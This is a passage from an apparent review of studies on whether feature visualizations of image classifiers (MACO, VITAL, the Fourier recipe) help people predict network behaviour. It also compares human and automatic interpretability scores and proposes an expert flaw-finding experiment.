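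Fel and colleagues ran a pilot with 42 people in which they positioned the squares as in the 2021 experiment. People who saw no visualizations were already right 83% of the time, because one square often covered only background. In the main study, they moved that square onto another object or another part of the same object.

They report the results as differences in log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the chance of a correct answer. To make these easier to read, the last column shows what each difference would mean for someone who is right 60% of the time without images:

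| Images | Log-odds, compared with no images | Example accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 60% |
| Fourier recipe | 0.26 | 66% |
| MACO with mask | 0.69 | 75% |
| MACO without mask | 0.92 | 79% |

People predicted the network significantly better with either version of MACO than with the Fourier recipe or no images. The Fourier recipe didn't differ significantly from no images, but that isn't evidence that it has no effect. Subtracting the published differences gives it an advantage of 0.26 in log-odds over no images. This is close to the 0.30 that corresponds to the rise from 60% to 67% in the 2021 experiment, so the two studies are consistent with the same small benefit.

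MACO's improvement is substantial, but all the units tested were class outputs, such as "peacock" and "broccoli". Someone who recognises a peacock in the MACO image can choose the copy in which the peacock is easier to see. The word "peacock" might have worked just as well, but Fel and colleagues didn't test class names or photographs as references. The study also provides no evidence about middle-layer units, which have no names.

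Görgün and colleagues asked 58 people about VITAL, which matches the activations of real images. The study had three parts:

- Rate from 1 to 5 how well an image matches a given class name.
- Rate how well an image matches photographs that strongly activate a unit inside the network.
- Describe an image without being told the class.

VITAL did best in all three parts. In the last, a language model compared each description with the correct class name, and VITAL's median similarity was more than 0.2 higher than that of the other methods. This is good evidence that the images are recognisable.

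People don't predict anything about the network in any of the three parts. VITAL's usual class images don't depend on the final class weights, so replacing those weights with random ones would ruin the network's classifications without changing people's ratings. The second part also suits VITAL particularly well because the method builds its images to match strongly activating photographs.

A separate study with 42 people did follow the prediction protocol, again on ResNet-50:

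| Method | Class outputs | Units inside the network |
|---|---|---|
| VITAL | 100% | 95.2% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | not applicable |
| MACO | 92.9% | 88.9% |
| Fourier recipe | 90.5% | 87.3% |

These scores make it hard to tell the methods apart. The percentages for class outputs are consistent with 42 answers per method, which would put VITAL four correct answers ahead of the Fourier recipe. Görgün and colleagues report no condition without images, and the 83% in Fel and colleagues' pilot suggests that people might have scored above chance without them. The study covered only four classes and nine inner units, so the choice of units could also have changed the results a lot.

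### Automatic substitutes for participants

Experiments with people are slow and expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated in 2023 that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), participants needed 25 minutes on average to explain two sparse-autoencoder features and predict their activations.

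*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) gives the same test to a program. The program uses a measure of image similarity to compare each of the two question photographs with the references, then picks the photograph that is most similar to any reference. If the highest similarities for the two photographs are 0.8 and 0.3, it picks the first. The unit's score is the program's accuracy over many questions.

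Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, developed this approach into a score that correlates well with human results. Brendel Group's interactive charts for the paper, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, show that the score reproduces the 2023 human ranking of the networks. But that ranking came from the task in which people can eliminate the wrong answer, and correcting for elimination reversed the order of ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. The automatic score may therefore have the same problem.

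Other papers measure how consistent a unit's example images are, without testing prediction. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) calculates how clearly the images share a theme and whether they contain several themes. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) uses GPT-5.4 to judge whether a single visual feature explains the 20 images that most activate a neuron, shown with heatmaps. A set of clock images could pass either check even if the unit responds to curves rather than clocks.

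These programs mostly evaluate units through natural images, so they can't show whether a visualization adds anything. The 2023 similarity test left visualizations out because they had scored lower in tests with people. Running it on MACO or VITAL images would take little effort, but a similarity measure might handle unnatural images differently from a person, so researchers would need to check the results against human answers.

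### Use by experts alongside other tools

Researchers use visualizations alongside photographs and further experiments, which is very different from making a quick choice between two images. A visualization could be valuable to them even if it is a poor guide on its own.

Existing results offer little support for the idea that visualizations are more useful to experts or when combined with photographs, but the experiments don't test this properly. Ten of the 23 people in Borowski and colleagues' second experiment were familiar with convolutional networks, and they did no better than the others. In the 2021 experiment, people were as accurate with a mix of visualizations and photographs as with photographs alone. But participants had only a few images and couldn't follow up on their ideas, and the mixed set contained fewer photographs than the photograph-only set.

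*Understanding AI from the Inside* defines a second measure that is closer to real use, which is how much an explanation raises the chance that someone fixes a model's error. To test visualizations this way, researchers could train classifiers with known flaws, such as relying on fencing to recognise llamas, and give them to two groups of experts. Both groups would have photographs and the usual analysis tools, but only one would have visualizations. The difference in how many flaws each group found and repaired would measure what the visualizations add.
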